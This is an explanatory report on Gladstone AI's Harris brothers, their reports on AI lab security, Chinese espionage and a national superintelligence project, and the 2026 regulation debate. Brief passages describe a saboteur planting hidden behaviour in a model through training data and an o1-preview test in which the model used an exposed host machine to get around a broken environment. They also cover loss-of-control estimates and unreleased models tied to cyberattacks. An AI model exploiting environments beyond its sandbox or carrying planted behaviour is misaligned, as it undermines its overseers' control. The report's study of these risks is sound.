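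By 2026 the debate had shifted. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had mostly pursued modest measures such as transparency laws because nothing more had seemed possible. He argued that recent evidence, above all the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure, had made the risks undeniable. He called for mandatory testing that went beyond Trump's executive order on AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

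That summer, AI companies' experiments with unreleased models led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) concluded that regulators must oversee development and testing as well as released products. Gladstone's licensing proposal had covered both stages. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called for government power to block risky training but still opposed a general pause.

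None of this has proved Allen wrong. By early December 2026, Amodei's proposal was not law, and he had asked for power to stop dangerous training, which is narrower than a ban on all training above a certain size. Allen had also allowed for a change of policy after a shock, and the events of 2026 may yet count as one. The resemblance between the two proposals also doesn't show that Gladstone influenced Amodei. Amodei had testified to the Senate about AI's dangers in July 2023, and the 2024 plan cited him.

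## The turn to lab security and superintelligence, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 action plan proposed a government agency to license AI developers and treated poor security at the labs as one danger among several. The brothers' next report, about a year later, left out the agency and dealt mainly with how to keep China from stealing or sabotaging American AI.

### Complaints from inside the labs

The brothers had heard about poor security while interviewing people for the action plan. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported some of what they had learned, including that AI researchers worked remotely from places like Starbucks and that some ran experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision. Edouard also retold an insider's story about a lab security official who seemed to know little about Chinese technology theft.

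Harris and Harris (2025) went further in *America's Superintelligence Project*, reporting insiders' claims that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models and that executives at some labs had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. One researcher described a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. On a lab tour, another researcher took Jeremie aside and urged him to recommend that the government nationalize frontier AI research.

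Soon after the 2025 report came out, Jeremie told Nathan Labenz in *Securing Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that OpenAI employees were nervous about talking to him and begged him not to tell anyone they had. He said people at Anthropic also sometimes disagreed with their leaders but seemed comfortable saying so.

Others soon took up the idea of a government project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, had criticized the company's security in an internal memo before it fired him, allegedly for leaking information. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a long essay arguing that developers might well build superintelligence before 2030. He predicted that once officials grasped the stakes, they would consider locking down the labs or even nationalizing them.

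In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Middle East Institute quoted the recommendation in its comments on federal AI policy as a sign of where US policy was heading. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the technology policy group SCSP, also called for "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. The brothers examined whether the United States could keep such a project secure.

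### What the brothers meant by superintelligence

Edouard told The Cognitive Revolution that a superintelligence would surpass people by at least as much as an adult surpasses a toddler. He said AGI would be closer to human level, though it might think ten or a hundred times faster than a person. Jeremie thought the idea of superintelligence also implied a process in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. A system that beats people at everything beats them at AI research, so it would almost certainly come from earlier AI systems that had improved their successors.

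Lab employees told Harris and Harris in interviews that the labs' actual plan was to build agents that could do AI research, use them to build better agents, and repeat. Employees at one lab said that AI had written as much as half of its codebase by February 2025, and they expected the share to reach 75% by the end of the year. The brothers did not name the lab, which makes the forecast hard to check.

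Labenz doubted that a superintelligence would be good at everything. Researchers had found ways to beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their blind spots. He hoped that AI might become reliable enough to discover drugs but never enough for anyone to trust it in war. Jeremie found some comfort in this, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (he guessed 20%). It might therefore fail partway through something dangerous and give its developers a warning. But he thought reliability at AI research mattered most, because a system good enough at that could find and fix its other weaknesses.

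### A year of interviews

The brothers spent 12 months on the 2025 report and interviewed over 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former intelligence officers, data center builders, constitutional lawyers and export control experts. They also visited data centers with former special forces operators. On one visit in November 2024, the team assessed a site that housed AI clusters for one of the largest cloud companies.

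They published the 62-page report on April 22, 2025, the date OECD's *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025) gives for TIME's story about it. They blacked out many passages, including whole recommendations, and randomized the length of the gaps so nobody could guess the missing words. They said an unredacted version had circulated inside the Trump White House in the preceding weeks, according to Perrigo's TIME story, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The White House did not respond to TIME's questions.

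It is unclear who paid for the work, and the brothers named no funder. Raw Story's *'Brutal gut-punch': Report details new national security threat posed by China* called the report "government-sponsored", but it was summarizing TIME's article, which said only that Gladstone consults for the government. Raw Story may have confused the report with the 2024 action plan, which the State Department paid for.

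### Data centers and Chinese parts

The former operators found that a determined attacker could disable a $2 billion data center for $20,000 to $30,000. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. Harris and Harris withheld the method but said preventing such attacks would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. This is one of their more useful findings because the fix is worth its low cost whether or not superintelligence is near.

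The supply chain would be much harder to fix. Chinese companies make many of the electrical and cooling parts that data centers need, and some parts have no other supplier. The brothers feared that China could tamper with these parts, or deliver them late while it built its own data centers. Days after OpenAI announced Stargate, its huge American data center project, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure. News reports usually put this at $137 billion, but the brothers preferred $275 billion, which adjusts for lower prices in China. That is a fair measure for Chinese labor and equipment, but Jeremie acknowledged to Labenz that China was also buying American chips, which lower Chinese wages don't make cheaper.

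American AI also depends on Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has a factory in Arizona. The brothers estimated that it could process about 16,000 usable silicon wafers a month, enough for 11.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips a year at 60 chips per wafer if the factory made nothing else. But the chips would still need packaging, the step that connects them to memory and power, and almost all of TSMC's capacity for that was in Taiwan. If China invaded Taiwan, the United States could be left with many chips it couldn't package.

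One expert told the brothers that protecting a data center against most operations by leading intelligence services would take at least 18 months to two years. Protection against those services' top-priority operations would almost certainly require new buildings. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the outside institute IAPS, also concluded that the data centers that companies were building were not on track to resist advanced attacks by foreign states.

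The brothers wanted former special forces operators to test designs before construction began, and intelligence agencies to help design the buildings and chips. They proposed purchase guarantees to bring chip packaging to the United States, and exemptions from environmental review for AI sites that met security requirements. They also wanted broader export controls, and suggested listing permitted buyers instead of banned ones because Chinese companies could evade the existing list by setting up subsidiaries. In one case, the United States had restricted only one of two chip factories, although a bridge for moving wafers between them effectively made them a single plant.

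### Has China penetrated every lab?

Harris and Harris wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all American frontier labs. The public cases they cited show that China wants American companies' sensitive information and sometimes gets it, but not that it has a presence inside every lab. A Chinese hacking group had sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees in an attempted breach. A former Google engineer had stolen AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms. State-backed hackers had obtained a Microsoft key that gave them access to encrypted data on the company's cloud servers.

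The remaining claims rest on unnamed sources. A former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence gave the brothers the assessment that all the labs were severely penetrated. A former senior intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had reached university students in China. The brothers also told Perrigo about an attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center, and a failed attack that could have shut down a similar site for months. They did not name the companies.

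Greg Allen, who had doubted that the government would adopt the 2024 plan's training limits, was more sympathetic this time. He told TIME that criminal gangs had already reached Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services were far more capable than the gangs. That comparison makes successful spying at some labs likely, but it does not establish that every lab has been penetrated or what China learned. The brothers' advice to assume that China already knew all the labs' algorithmic secrets is sensible for planning defenses, but the assumption has not been proven.

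Their most specific complaint concerned OpenAI. A former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that together would have let someone reach and copy the weights of its most valuable model. He said managers had known about them for months without acting, and he didn't know whether they had since been fixed. An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and that a board committee oversaw a "rigorous security program". Both accounts may be accurate. The brothers themselves reported that lab security had improved somewhat since 2024, though nowhere near enough to stop a foreign government.

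### Chinese researchers at American labs

A spy has to copy a large file to steal a model's weights but can memorize an algorithmic insight. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some of these insights could make training ten times more efficient and took only ten minutes to explain. If a model would cost $10 billion to train with public methods, such an insight could cut the cost to $1 billion.

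This is why the brothers worried about the labs' employees. A senior researcher told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that "a pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Former intelligence officers said China pressures such people through relatives and property on the mainland, starting with a relative's career or medical care and escalating to imprisonment. They said it also targets American citizens of Chinese origin.

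These claims need careful handling because the brothers did not say how many Chinese nationals worked at any lab or estimate how many people had given in to pressure. Their most vivid story, about Chinese students at Berkeley who panicked when a power cut kept them from making a required check-in, came from an unnamed former official and did not involve lab employees. Someone whose mother has been threatened is a possible victim, and the threat alone does not show that they are a spy.

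The brothers acknowledged that Chinese researchers had been "invaluable" to American technology and that the labs would lose some of their best people by excluding them. They proposed vetting individuals and expanding a program that lets national laboratories hire foreigners. But they also wanted an executive order allowing labs to dismiss people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination suits. If those checks gave heavy weight to family in China, they would do the most harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

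### Keeping control of the AI and of the project

The brothers still worried about loss of control, which they argued could not be separated from security. A saboteur with access to the training data might plant hidden behavior in a model that its owners believed they controlled.

Harris and Harris cited a test of OpenAI's o1-preview model. The testers asked it to retrieve a string of text from a program, but a bug kept the program from starting. Without being told to, the model looked for the cause, discovered that the testers had left part of the host machine exposed, and used this to get the text another way. It was still doing its assigned task, so the test is better evidence that AI can find unexpected methods than that it has its own goals.

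They also asked 12 current and former lab researchers how likely humans were to lose control of a superintelligence. Most estimates fell between 10% and 80%. Researchers with a financial stake in a lab gave similar answers to those without one, which the brothers took as evidence against the theory that people in the industry exaggerate the danger to win favorable regulation. With only 12 people, though, they could have missed a sizable difference.

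If a project did keep its AI secure and under control, a few people would hold enormous power. The brothers modeled their plan for dividing that power on the command system for nuclear weapons. They wanted several leaders to approve major decisions and a full-time official to watch for signs that the AI was escaping control. They also wanted researchers to be able to speak directly to the project's overseers, because insiders had complained that the labs' policy teams filtered what reached the government.

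They considered the Energy Department the most likely candidate to supervise the project, but most of the experts they consulted did not think the government could run it day to day. Private labs would do the research, and investors would earn money from models that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight. The whole project would probably cost more than the $300 billion that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025.

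The most aggressive recommendation was to slow China down, partly through offensive operations that the brothers mostly redacted. They admitted that this could escalate, but argued that a private lab nearing superintelligence would provoke China anyway. Their argument shows that both courses carry some risk, but not that the risks are equal.

### The argument over a deal with China

Perrigo found the report "hawkish in tone" but noted that it took no position on whether to start a national project. Labenz read it as a warning that the United States could protect such a project from China only by fixing a huge number of weaknesses, compromising some of its core values and concentrating power in very few hands. He expected some people to read it instead as a blueprint for winning the race. He would rather try to rebuild trust with China, however poor the odds, so that the two countries could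 develop AI safely together. He reasoned that Americans share much more with the Chinese than with any AI, but admitted that his hope might be naive.

The brothers told The Cognitive Revolution that two camps were ignoring each other's best evidence. AI safety researchers concluded that everyone must slow down because nobody knew how to control a superintelligence. National security officials, who had watched China break agreements, concluded that the United States must race. The brothers thought both camps were right about the facts, which left very few good options.

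Harris and Harris objected that neither side of a deal could check whether the other was keeping it. Inspectors have had some success verifying limits on nuclear technology, but the equivalent for AI would need tamper-proof chips that could reveal or block forbidden training, and those were years away. They added that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They pointed to Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and to China's refusal to discuss its nuclear buildup.

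This was a change from 2024, when their plan had ended with an international treaty. They had not given up on a treaty entirely, and wanted a national project to help develop the technology to verify one. Labenz also wanted to build the technical foundations for cooperation, and differed from the brothers mainly over what to do before the technology existed. The brothers wanted to secure the labs and hold back China to gain time, but they conceded that pushing ahead without a way to control superintelligence could do more harm than good. Edouard told Labenz that, under current conditions, it was unclear whether a superintelligence would give the country that built it much advantage, because it would do "its own thing". If he was right, being ahead of China would be of little use unless the United States stopped before building a superintelligence it couldn't control. The brothers hoped that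 better intelligence on China's progress would make stopping possible.

### A wider audience

By then the brothers were also speaking to the public. Jeremie co-hosted *Last Week in AI*, a news podcast that Labenz said he almost never missed. Around spring 2024 the brothers appeared on Joe Rogan's show, reaching millions of people by Labenz's account. In early 2025 they discussed AI and warfare on a Fox News program, according to Fox News' *Gladstone AI CEOs outline how artificial intelligence will become ‘critical’*.

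They also found officials more receptive. In a 2025 comment on GreaterWrong, Edouard Harris recalled resistance "behind the scenes" when they tried to get words like "extinction" and even "AGI" into the 2024 plan, most of which they had written in 2023. He did not say who had objected. He wrote that in 2023 they were lucky to find a single believer among the skeptics in government, but that by 2025 "entire offices" took AGI seriously. He gave most of the credit to "Situational Awareness". It got little coverage in the mainstream press, but he said everyone in the relevant circles had read it by the end of 2024.

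Edouard was describing the people he met, and officials who agree to a briefing on AGI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. Still, the commission's call for a Manhattan Project shows that the idea had spread beyond Gladstone's contacts. This interest had not yet produced a policy, and Jeremie told Labenz that the new administration's views on the technology, its dangers and the race with China were all "still very much up in the air". There were also practical obstacles, as Edouard wrote that some key officials did not read SemiAnalysis, a specialist publication on the chip industry, because they would have had to pay for it themselves and ethics rules kept them from accepting free subscriptions.

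Gladstone kept working for the government after the report came out. The Air Force's January 2026 order for flight-test work appears to be the company's latest dated activity in public records.
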